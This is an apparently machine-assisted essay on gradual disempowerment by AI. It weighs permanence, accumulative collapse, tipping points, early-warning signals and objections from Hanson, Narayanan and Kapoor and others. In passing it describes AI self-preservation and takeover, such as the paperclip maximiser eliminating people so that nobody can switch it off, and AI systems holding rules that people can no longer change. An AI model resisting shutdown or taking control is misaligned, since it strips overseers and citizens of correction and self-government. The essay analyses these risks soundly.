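Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported the summary back. Opinions in all four simulations converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps, averaging near 0.5, and ended at around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

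This shows that such a loop can produce agreement on an extreme view, but the design made agreement likely. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that could have changed their minds. Real people also talk to each other and read other sources.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They scored the diversity of users' messages from 0, where every concept is identical, to 1, where all are unrelated. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

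Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as one would expect if training on users' views made their messages more alike. Other ways of measuring diversity gave unclear results for one of the three switches. In all six analyses of the most active 1% of users, diversity appeared to fall after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither used the main measure.

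Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not know what caused the drops. Users may have changed which tasks they brought to each model. The study also measured the subjects people wrote about, and someone can ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing any beliefs. While a year of conversations can give an early warning of lock-in, it can't show that a loss of diversity is permanent.

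### Judging permanence in advance

No amount of data could completely settle whether a loss of influence is permanent, because nobody can observe that it will last forever. For example, a regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 61% chance of surviving 50 years, so surviving that long is weak evidence about whether a regime will fall in the next century or never.

Finnveden and colleagues treat permanence as a probability, the one an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. No such observer exists, but people can look for the things that usually bring regimes down, such as soldiers who could refuse orders, foreign powers that could intervene and rulers who will die. In year 30, residents of the invented country could see that they no longer controlled the rules, even if they couldn't say how long this would last.

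Another option is to define a catastrophe by how long the bad state is expected to last. A regime with a constant 1% chance of ending each year would last 100 years on average, and one with a 0.01% chance would last 10,000 years. A legislature could choose a threshold and act when the estimate passed it, without waiting for proof that the state was permanent.

A regime's expected duration is an average over possible outcomes, so it can be very long even if the regime will probably fall soon. For example, a regime with a 90% chance of falling within ten years and a 10% chance of lasting a million years has an expected duration of over 100,000 years.

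### Good states that last

Lock-in can't be a catastrophe by itself, because people could also lock in something good, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later.

MacAskill's use of variance illustrates the problem. Suppose the future has an equal chance of being worth 0 or 100, so its expected value is 50. Locking in either outcome removes all the variance, but locking in 100 doubles the expected value, while locking in 0 reduces it to 0.

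The obvious solution is to count only bad permanent states as catastrophes. The date of the catastrophe then depends on a value judgement, and people might disagree about a permanent state in which everyone is rich but has no influence. One could answer that a state is bad if people can't revise it, because they may be wrong about what is good. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not simply inherit their parents' views, and that a society would lose such generations if it could choose its descendants' values.

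Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except the ones that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. By this standard, the invented country could have made its rules very stable without a catastrophe if residents had kept the power to change them by voting. But voters with unlimited power could also vote to give it up permanently. To prevent this, a country would need at least one rule that voters couldn't change, and so would have to accept a small amount of lock-in.

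### A decline that ends after 500 years

Suppose people all over the world lose their influence and struggle to meet their basic needs for 500 years, and then recover. With a population of 10 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, more than 60 billion people would live through some part of this. Yet it would not count as a catastrophe if catastrophes had to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues count a state that eventually ends as global value lock-in only if it lasts at least millions of years.

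A defender could reply that the requirement applies only to existential catastrophes. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, 500 years are 0.05% of its future, so the decline could be the worst event in history without destroying humanity's long-term potential. This reply is reasonable for someone comparing threats to the distant future, but it is much less useful to a government, which has good reason to prevent 500 years of misery whatever happens afterwards.

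Greaves tests the permanence requirement with a more extreme case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from human extinction. Greaves still sees a case for requiring permanence, because it would focus attention on the threats that people realistically face. That is a reason to study permanent losses separately, but temporary losses could still be as bad.

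MacAskill's approach has no sharp cut-off, since 500 years would be half of humanity's future if it had only 1,000 years left. If expected duration is what matters, the onset of the decline would count as a catastrophe if people at the start had good reason to think it would never end, despite the later recovery. It might not count if they had good reason to expect it to end after 500 years, though the same people would suffer for just as long.

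## The view that accumulated damage becomes catastrophic when it triggers collapse

By year 40, residents of the invented country have had no power over their rules for ten years, but their hospitals, banks and courts still work. Some people would call it a catastrophe only when these failed too. On this view, slow damage matters because it leaves a society too weak to survive a shock, and the catastrophe is the collapse that follows.

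### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. One of her examples is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system trying to make as many paperclips as possible seizes resources and might eliminate people so that nobody can switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

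In the paperclip story, a single system does all the damage. It reaches almost every part of the world economy, and each gain makes the next easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary systems each harm one area, such as banking or the news, and the harms combine because these areas depend on each other. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly raises the danger of a catastrophic war.

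*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same two labels to classify systemic risks. Its accumulative risks include the erosion of shared knowledge, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement. This use of "accumulative" is broader than Kasirzadeh's, because values could become locked in without a collapse.

### From a small disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect each other. The argument begins with a small disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance spreads to other systems that rely on the model, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. It may grow as it spreads, because each system builds on the flawed results of the last. It can also feed back on itself. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more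 surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Finally, the whole system may reach a critical threshold, where a small push suddenly changes its overall state.

Electricity grids show that the early stages are realistic, since the failure of one power station can overload others and black out a large area. But engineers can usually restart the stations. A chain of failures becomes an existential catastrophe only if people can't repair the damage, so most of the disagreement is about whether they could.

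Kasirzadeh expects the damage to last because society also becomes less able to correct itself, so later disruptions are more likely to make existing problems worse.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into the networked devices in people's homes.

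Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Minor errors in AI systems grow into serious failures that reach hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

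The scenario shows how different harms could combine, but its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster in any year. Kasirzadeh argues more generally that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that had become fragile enough. To show that accumulated damage was decisive in the scenario, one would have to argue that the world of 2025 could have recovered from the same attack.

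Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread quickly, but not that their effects are permanent.

Damage also does not always accumulate. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* found that downturns made the surviving populations more resilient. It speculates that downturns gave people opportunities to learn about their land and strengthen the networks through which they shared knowledge. A society in which AI handled every emergency might lose those opportunities. But the finding is a reason not to assume that each disruption leaves people weaker. *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly criticizes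 Kasirzadeh's scenario for including only feedback that makes the risks worse.

### A slow process that ends in an event

The catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes develops slowly but ends in an event with a specific date. If a frontier model carried out the attack on the power grids without meaningful human oversight, the attack could meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident. Gradual disempowerment may never include such an event, because people could lose their influence while the power grids kept working and the economy grew.

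Even the accumulative view allows two dates for a catastrophe. If a society becomes so fragile that the next severe storm will destroy it, the catastrophe could date from the collapse, but someone who uses Greaves's definition might date it to when the society became fragile, perhaps a decade before the storm.

The gap between these dates makes it risky to wait for a warning. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the proposal that a serious accident might persuade the public to support a ban on dangerous AI. She thinks this is less likely to work for some accumulative risks. In her example, decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. Until reserves fell below a certain level, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked robust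 until it was close to collapse.

### What a threshold means

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a critical threshold, but she explicitly leaves its value to other work. She suggests that anyone setting one should consider risk assessments, historical precedents and expert opinion, and update the threshold regularly.

A short equation shows what a threshold is:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of a system, where higher is better, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. The pressure on the system is r, and lowering r pushes x down. The equation illustrates the idea but does not model society. Nobody knows what x and r would be for a whole country, or whether they would be related this way.

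The system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero. A resting state is stable if x returns to it after a small disturbance. For some values of r, the system has two stable states with an unstable one between them. If a shock pushes x from the upper state to below the unstable one, x keeps falling to the lower state.

| r | Upper stable state | Lower stable state | Sudden fall in x needed to tip the system |
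|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.16 | None | No fall is enough |
| 0.38 | 1.15 | −0.63 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −1.09 | 0.67 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | −1.13 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 | 0.11 |
| −0.39 | None | −1.16 | Already tipping |

Suppose r is 0 and x is 1, and r then falls slowly. At first x changes little, and it is still 0.63 when r reaches −0.38. The upper state disappears when r reaches about −0.385, and x falls to about −1.16. Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, give the exact threshold as −√(4/27). Lowering r from −0.38 to −0.39 therefore reduces x almost five times as much as lowering it from 0 to −0.38.

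Once x has fallen, restoring r to −0.385 does not bring it back, because the lower state is also stable. Even restoring r to 0 leaves x at −1. The lower state disappears, and x rises again, only when r exceeds +0.385. This pattern is called hysteresis. The system falls at one level of pressure and recovers at another, so its state depends on its history as well as on the current pressure. *Mean-field theory for double-well systems on degree-heterogeneous networks* (2022) describes the same pattern in a similar equation, of a type that scientists have used to model ecosystems and ice sheets.

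The last column of the table is the closest to Kasirzadeh's account. Accumulated damage corresponds to a lower r, and her triggering event corresponds to a sudden fall in x. A shock has to reduce x by more than 1 to tip the system when r is 0, but only by about a ninth as much when r is −0.38.

However, recovery is still possible under hysteresis. It is harder than prevention because people have to raise r far above the level at which the system collapsed. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes is unrecoverable only if something also stops the survivors from raising r that far.

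Kohler and colleagues also studied networks of such systems that influence each other. In their model, each part tends to pull its neighbours towards its own state, and the average of a large network behaves much like a single system with one tipping point. This fits Kasirzadeh's emphasis on connections. But they started every part at the unstable point, where a small push can tip it, so their result shows how tipping spreads but doesn't show how likely it is to begin.

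### Whether societies have thresholds

Lenton, who studies tipping points, holds that they exist in social systems as well as in the climate. The knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues has a tipping point, but only if people cut their learning effort sharply when the reward for learning falls. Vredenburgh's account of bank reserves also implies one.

The evidence from finance is less clear. *Lack of critical slowing down suggests that financial meltdowns are not critical transitions* (2016, cited in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, 2024) casts doubt on whether markets cross this kind of threshold when they crash. According to its full title, rising variability could still signal systemic risk. A market can be fragile in the way Vredenburgh describes without following the equation.

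Kasirzadeh's practical proposals don't depend on the equation. Central banks use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock, and she recommends developing similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI. She also wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole financial system. These bodies could look for growing fragility without knowing exactly where the threshold for collapse is, but they would still have to decide how much fragility is too much.

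### Early-warning signals

In the equation, x recovers from small disturbances more slowly as r approaches the threshold, which researchers call critical slowing down. The recovery rate is 3x² − 1, which is 2 when r is 0 and 0.19 when r is −0.38, so a small disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, derive two signs of critical slowing down that researchers can look for in ordinary records. Successive measurements become more alike, because the effects of each disturbance last longer, and the measurements vary more widely. With one unit of time between measurements, the correlation between each measurement and the next rises from about 0.14 to 0.83 as r falls from 0 to −0.38. An analyst could notice these signs without knowing the equation or the threshold, which is why the method appeals to people who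 study societies.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos et al., 2024) found that most early warnings worked in the majority of the case studies it reviewed. But researchers often test these signals on systems they already know to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains why this can mislead. If someone simulates many stable populations, a few will collapse by chance. The records of those few can show the same rising variation as those of a population approaching a threshold. Someone who examined only the collapses would think the signal had predicted them.

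False alarms also occur because whole classes of systems always produce early-warning signals even though they have no critical transition, according to *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019). Analysts can make a test stricter, but then it will miss more real transitions. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) concludes that reliable detection can be difficult even in the best case.

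Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 societies are near a threshold. A test detects 90% of them but also raises a false alarm for 30% of the others. It would produce 45 correct alarms and 285 false ones, so for a government that received an alarm, the chance that its society was near a threshold would be only about 14%.

The method can also miss a collapse. Fang and colleagues explain that it works mainly when slowly changing pressure removes a stable state. It fails when a random shock tips the system, or when the pressure changes too fast for the system to keep up. Kasirzadeh's scenario has elements of both, since a cyberattack starts the collapse and firms adopt AI too quickly for workers to retrain. Critical slowing down might reveal the growing weakness beforehand, but it couldn't predict the attack.

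Early-warning signals have often performed disappointingly in real systems. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that they had limited applicability to data from lakes, which are much simpler than societies. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similar failure for honey bee colony collapse.

### Early warnings in the Pueblo societies

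Researchers have rarely applied these methods to human societies. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) applied them to unusually good archaeological data from what is now the south-western United States. Annual records of construction and climate covered eight centuries, during which Pueblo societies went through five major transformations. Signs of declining resilience came before four of them.

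This is the best evidence here that a society can become measurably fragile before it changes abruptly. However, five transformations are a small sample, and all were in one region. They were also shifts to new beliefs, social practices and styles of art and architecture, which are very different from the unrecoverable collapse of a global civilisation.

The analysis would be hard to repeat for AI. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* warns that the power to detect a signal depends on the length of the record and on how often and how accurately people take measurements. Annual figures for the invented country would give only 40 data points by year 40, compared with about 800 for the Pueblo societies.

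*Network resilience* (2020) reports that in models where people and their environment affect each other, human responses can partly hide the signals. A signal may also be ambiguous, because it can come before either a collapse or a successful rescue. Even a correct signal is useful only if it arrives early enough for people to act.

### A decline with no threshold

Some declines have no threshold to find. In the equation, the term +x makes the two stable states possible, because it pushes x further from zero in whichever direction it has already moved. Changing its sign gives

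dx/dt = r − x − x³

Each value of r now has exactly one stable state. Lowering r from −0.38 to −0.39 reduces x by less than 0.01, and restoring r fully restores x, so there is no sudden fall and no hysteresis. But x can still fall without limit if r keeps falling.

If human influence declines like this, looking for a threshold could be misleading. Investigators might find none and conclude that people are safe, or they might get a false alarm of the kind Jäger and Füllsack describe and predict a collapse that never comes. It would be better to measure influence directly and decide how little is too little. That decision requires a value judgement, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

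A smooth decline can also be hard to reverse. People can always raise r again in the equation, but those in the invented country lose the power to do so in year 30.

### The invented country in year 40

On this view, no catastrophe has occurred in the invented country by year 40. Society survived the supply failure in year 36, which shows only that it could withstand a shock of that size. To learn more, officials could compare how long the hospitals took to recover with how long they took after similar failures decades earlier. They could also switch off the AI systems in one hospital for a day, with people ready to turn them back on, and see what the staff could manage without them.

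If a larger failure destroyed the country in year 45, this view would date the catastrophe to that year, although the weakness that made it possible had developed much earlier. If the systems instead ran smoothly for the next thousand years, there would be no collapse and so no date to assign, even though residents never regained control of the rules. Kasirzadeh doesn't rule out calling such an outcome catastrophic if it happened worldwide. Her definition of existential risk doesn't require a collapse, and she accepts that AI may lead to catastrophe in ways other than the two she compares.

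## The view that gradual change of this kind is not a catastrophe

Some people would say that the only catastrophe in the invented country's forty years was the accident in year 36, when the supply failure killed 200 people. Others would doubt that a real country would let AI's share of decisions rise by 2 percentage points every year for four decades without resisting.

How likely gradual disempowerment is and whether it would be a catastrophe are separate questions. If people are likely to resist it, or if AI spreads too slowly to cause it, the outcome is less likely but no less bad. In the same way, an asteroid strike would be a catastrophe even if no asteroid is on course to hit the Earth. Only an argument that the outcome would be acceptable bears on the definition of a catastrophe.

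### Resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe societies that move towards disaster almost unopposed. The feedback in their scenarios, he says, only makes the risks worse. In real societies, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, so he expects the path to branch, reverse or break off.

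How people interpret gradual change matters because their beliefs can affect the outcome. If customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. With AI, the belief could instead prevent the outcome, because people who expect to lose control may act in time to keep it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of very advanced AI bring about, perhaps before the technology exists. The possibility that people will act in time is hard to use as an argument for complacency, since they would act only if they took the warnings seriously.

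Workers have often resisted new machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, rebelled against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and the American screenwriters' union demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks workers displaced today may be better able to organise, because many are skilled professionals.

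But he concedes that the direct impact of the earlier revolts was often short-lived. A screenwriters' strike would also be much less effective against a studio that could make films without writers. The precedents therefore suggest that people will resist, but not that resistance will still work once AI can replace them.

Not everyone will want to resist, either. Jedlička expects some people to become "AI-loyalists" because their jobs depend on the industry or because they are attached to the systems. He cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Such bonds could lead some voters to defend AI.

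Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong social protection, China's Communist Party controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. A single worldwide path therefore looks unlikely. Suppose three blocs each have a 60% chance of losing human influence. The chance that all three lose it is about 22% if the outcomes are independent, and 60% if all three always have the same outcome. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a figure nearer 60%, because competition would push each bloc to automate when the others did.

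Jedlička does not claim that conflict would end well, since a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His paper is a good reason to doubt forecasts of smooth change, but he gives no probabilities, so it offers little support for expecting a safe outcome.

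### Slow diffusion

Another reason to doubt the forecast is that societies take a long time to absorb new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed societies. They mean the comparison as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

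"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a technology from its use in products and its diffusion through society. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. That last stage may take years, even if firms can buy the tool immediately. Narayanan adds a fourth stage, adaptation, in which people and institutions adjust to what they have adopted.

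In a later guide, 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks both come from its deployment, so individuals, organisations and policymakers have several points at which to intervene. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that build resilience to catastrophic risks over drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control. The essay argues that such measures will make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology.

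The obvious reply is that gradual disempowerment would happen through slow diffusion. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most decisions from an executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. The post also raises the question of what people will do once machines have replaced brain power as well as muscle power.

If the invented country automated at half the speed, AI's share of decisions would reach 70% in year 60 instead of year 30. Residents would have another thirty years to train checkers and protect their power to change the rules, which would help only if they used the time to do so. Each hospital could refuse to automate, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests, but refusing might put it at a disadvantage.

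The dispute was still open in 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from that year, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that isn't evidence against the essay's argument. According to daily.dev, Narayanan and Kapoor think middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of much faster change that Kokotajlo co-wrote, is hard to find because the two sides make different assumptions about what causes what. A more capable model would not settle the matter, since Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption matters more than capability. It would be more informative to know how many important decisions organisations have handed over to AI, and whether they can take them back.

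### Successors with other values

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that losing control to AI would be as alarming as it sounds, because every generation gives way to successors with different values. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AI systems are our descendants, not competing aliens. For at least ten thousand years, he says, people have passed on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture instead of DNA. He says developers are now giving AI human tendencies towards friendship, humour, law and democracy, which later systems will inherit. He compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case our descendants in space one day outnumber those on Earth.

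Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applies this reasoning to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarises it, they argue that we can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson replies that the same argument would count against our human descendants. We can't predict what they will want after centuries of natural selection and cultural change either, but few people think we should prevent them from existing. He answers the objection that AI would change faster by saying that human culture also changes quickly, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time apart from how much the creatures involved experience.

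People disagree about how much past generations would mind today's world. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Hanson lists changes that would trouble ancient people, such as our neglect of their gods and our lack of deference to elders. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an average ancient Greek would be shocked at first but then find much to value in our world.

Hanson's reassurance depends on AI values staying fairly close to ours. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that Hanson presumably would not accept AI systems that murdered people or overthrew governments. Hanson expects them to behave better because developers will design them for human social roles, and laws and social incentives will restrain them. This prediction could be wrong, and in gradual disempowerment people would also be losing influence over those laws and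 incentives.

AI might also remove a constraint that applied to past changes in values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observes that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A culture that no longer needed human labour could drift much further from what people need. Earlier generations mostly lost their influence to their successors by dying, but gradual disempowerment could happen to people who are still alive and need land, food and energy.

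In Lantz's account of the debate, Hanson says that change won't happen faster than we can adapt. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson answers that he means whoever dominates the economy. In gradual disempowerment, that would eventually be AI systems, which could adapt very well while people did not.

### Hanson's own slow catastrophe

Hanson does think some cultural change is harmful. He has warned of cultural drift, in which a society's norms change without enough competition between cultures to weed out damaging norms. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that since learning about drift, he sees his own culture "as broken". In *The End of Culture*, he suggests using markets to forecast how well small groups will thrive, then rewarding the groups' leaders when the forecasts rise and firing them when they fall. He admits it would be hard to make most people care about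 their group's long-term success, but they might care more about concrete goals that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people live in space.

AI could be another remedy. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that people who resist giving capitalism more control over human life will still let it control much of the world of AIs. Competition there might be strong enough to end the drift, if human-level AI arrives before our civilisation falls. People could block this by loving AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or by hating them too much.

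Hanson accepts that a civilisation can decline slowly towards disaster. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about which slow change to fear, and he would welcome a form of the competition that worries them. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview for The Trajectory, he applies a similar standard of adaptiveness to whatever comes after humanity. But a culture can be good at surviving and spreading without being good for the people in it, so they may have lost something even if it succeeds.

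### A handover that people choose

A handover might also be good in itself, especially if people chose it. Greaves holds that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if another kind of being replaced humans as the dominant species, provided the successors had the properties that make humans special. She takes these to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences. Even a takeover by AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if that AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

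An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the AI, or anyone it creates, can feel. Suppose people are considering a complete handover to AI, after which humans die out. A future run by people is worth 40, and one full of flourishing AI minds is worth 100. If the AI feels nothing and creates no one who does, its future is worth 0, the same as extinction.

| Chance that the AI minds flourish | Expected value after the handover | Change from 40 |
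|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Gain of 25% |
| 30% | 30 | Loss of 25% |
| 15% | 15 | Loss of 62.5% |

Under the 50% threshold, only the last case would be an existential catastrophe. The people who made the decision might have been equally willing in all three, so their consent can't show that the handover was good.

In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, humans survive and nobody replaces them as a species. If only welfare matters, their loss of influence need not be bad as long as they live well. But Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe, so someone who values self-government for its own sake can use her definition and still object.

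In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would give even AIs with different values some control of the future, much as he would give some to human children who did not share all his values. He thinks favouring human values over those of AI is largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective. But granting AIs some control is a much smaller step than losing nearly all of it, because people can share control and still keep their own say.

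Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered a similar suggestion that sharing control might seem less undesirable if people came to regard AIs as persons. He asked whether this meant capitulating in advance to whoever takes over, and added, "If so, can I have all your stuff?" This reply works against anyone who would change their values to suit the winner, but is less effective against Barnett, who thinks AI values deserve weight whoever wins.

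Recognising AIs as persons could also weaken people's claims on resources. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers research group, Duvenaud imagined that the resources needed to support people could instead be used to simulate perhaps millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally superior. Keeping a "legacy human" alive might then look irresponsible, and on a strictly impartial view it might be. Many people would take this as a reason to reject that view, while others would accept the conclusion.

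### Honest AI advisers

A more modest hope is that people keep their influence by acting through AI. If developers can make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend, each person could have an AI adviser that warns them of a growing loss of influence and acts on their behalf. People might then make few decisions themselves and still get what they want, as the clients of a good lawyer do. If this worked, the share of decisions made by AI would be a poor measure of human disempowerment.

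However, advice that is good for each person can be bad for everyone together. Suppose 20 firms are deciding whether to hand their decisions to AI. A firm's owner gains 10 by doing so, but each handover reduces every owner's influence over the economy by an amount worth 1. Whatever the others do, an owner who hands over comes out 9 ahead. If all 20 do it, each gains 10 and loses 20. Even if an honest adviser explained all of this, each owner would still have a reason to go ahead.

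Capable advisers might negotiate a binding agreement that their owners could not have reached alone, but they might also find ways for their owners to evade it. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger, and this is probably the most important uncertainty in the argument. Advisers would be most useful if people had them before the handovers began, while an agreement could still keep people in charge.

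### The accident in year 36

Someone who thinks the change in the invented country would not be bad can accept every line of the table. On this view, the retirements in year 15 ended one kind of work, and the rules passed to new guardians in year 30. The 200 deaths in year 36 were a tragedy, but accidents also happen in countries that people run. There is nothing else to explain if most residents live well.

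This verdict would be more persuasive if residents had knowingly agreed to the change in year 30. In the survey four years later, 80% were satisfied, but people can be satisfied with an arrangement they never agreed to, and by then residents could not have reversed it. Even an informed vote would have bound children who had no say.

The verdict also depends on the systems continuing to serve residents well. Suppose that in year 60 they began to let the hospitals run down because other uses of the money brought higher returns. Someone who judges only by how well people live would then say that a catastrophe began in year 60, although residents had been unable to change the rules since year 30.

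## Whether many harmless steps can add up to a catastrophe

AI's share of the important decisions in the invented country rises by the same 2 percentage points every year, and no single rise looks big enough to end the residents' self-government. Someone could therefore argue that they never lose it:

- A society governs itself if AI makes 10% of its important decisions without human review.
- If a society governs itself, it will still do so after handing over one more decision.
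- Therefore, a society that has handed over every decision still governs itself.

This is sorites reasoning, the inference that if one small step never makes the difference, no number of steps can. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to the 4th-century BC philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn what isn't a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap either. The conclusion is absurd, but philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

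The same reasoning also works in reverse. A society in which AI makes every important decision does not govern itself. Taking back one decision would not change that, so a society that took back all of them would still not govern itself. Anyone who uses the argument to show that delegation is harmless would also have to accept that people have no influence today.

Sometimes the argument fails for a simpler reason, which is that some decisions matter more than others. In year 30, the invented country's systems gain control over how their own rules are amended, and that one handover makes a difference. Such a step is worth looking for before turning to philosophy. But a country might hand over only decisions about benefit claims, loans and hospital admissions, each about as important as the last. The difficulty then is that "governs itself" is vague, in that it has borderline cases.

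### What theories of vagueness imply about the date

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If they are right, the argument's second premise is false, because there is a last decision that a society can hand over while still governing itself. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how people use the word, in ways too complicated for anyone to know fully. Even supporters of the theory admit that it is hard to believe.

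If they are right, the catastrophe has an exact date that nobody can discover. People would also learn of it late, because Williamson thinks we can know whether a vague word applies only in cases some distance from its boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 46% of decisions, which the invented country reaches in year 18, and people can be sure only when the share is at least 6 points away from it. Up to year 15, they would know that the country still governed itself. They would not know that it had stopped until year 21, three years after it happened.

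Supervaluationists think the meaning of a vague word leaves its boundary open. People could make the word precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them. If any limit from 40% to 70% is acceptable, the country governs itself until year 15 and does not after year 30. Between those years, it is neither true nor false that the country governs itself. A forecast that the country would lose its self-government before year 35 was true, a forecast that it would do so before year 12 was false, and a forecast that it would do so before year 22 was neither.

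The second premise is false on this theory too, because some handover crosses the limit wherever people put it. Supervaluationists therefore accept that there was a last day of self-government, but deny that any particular day can truly be called the last. Critics find it odd that there could be such a day without a true example of one.

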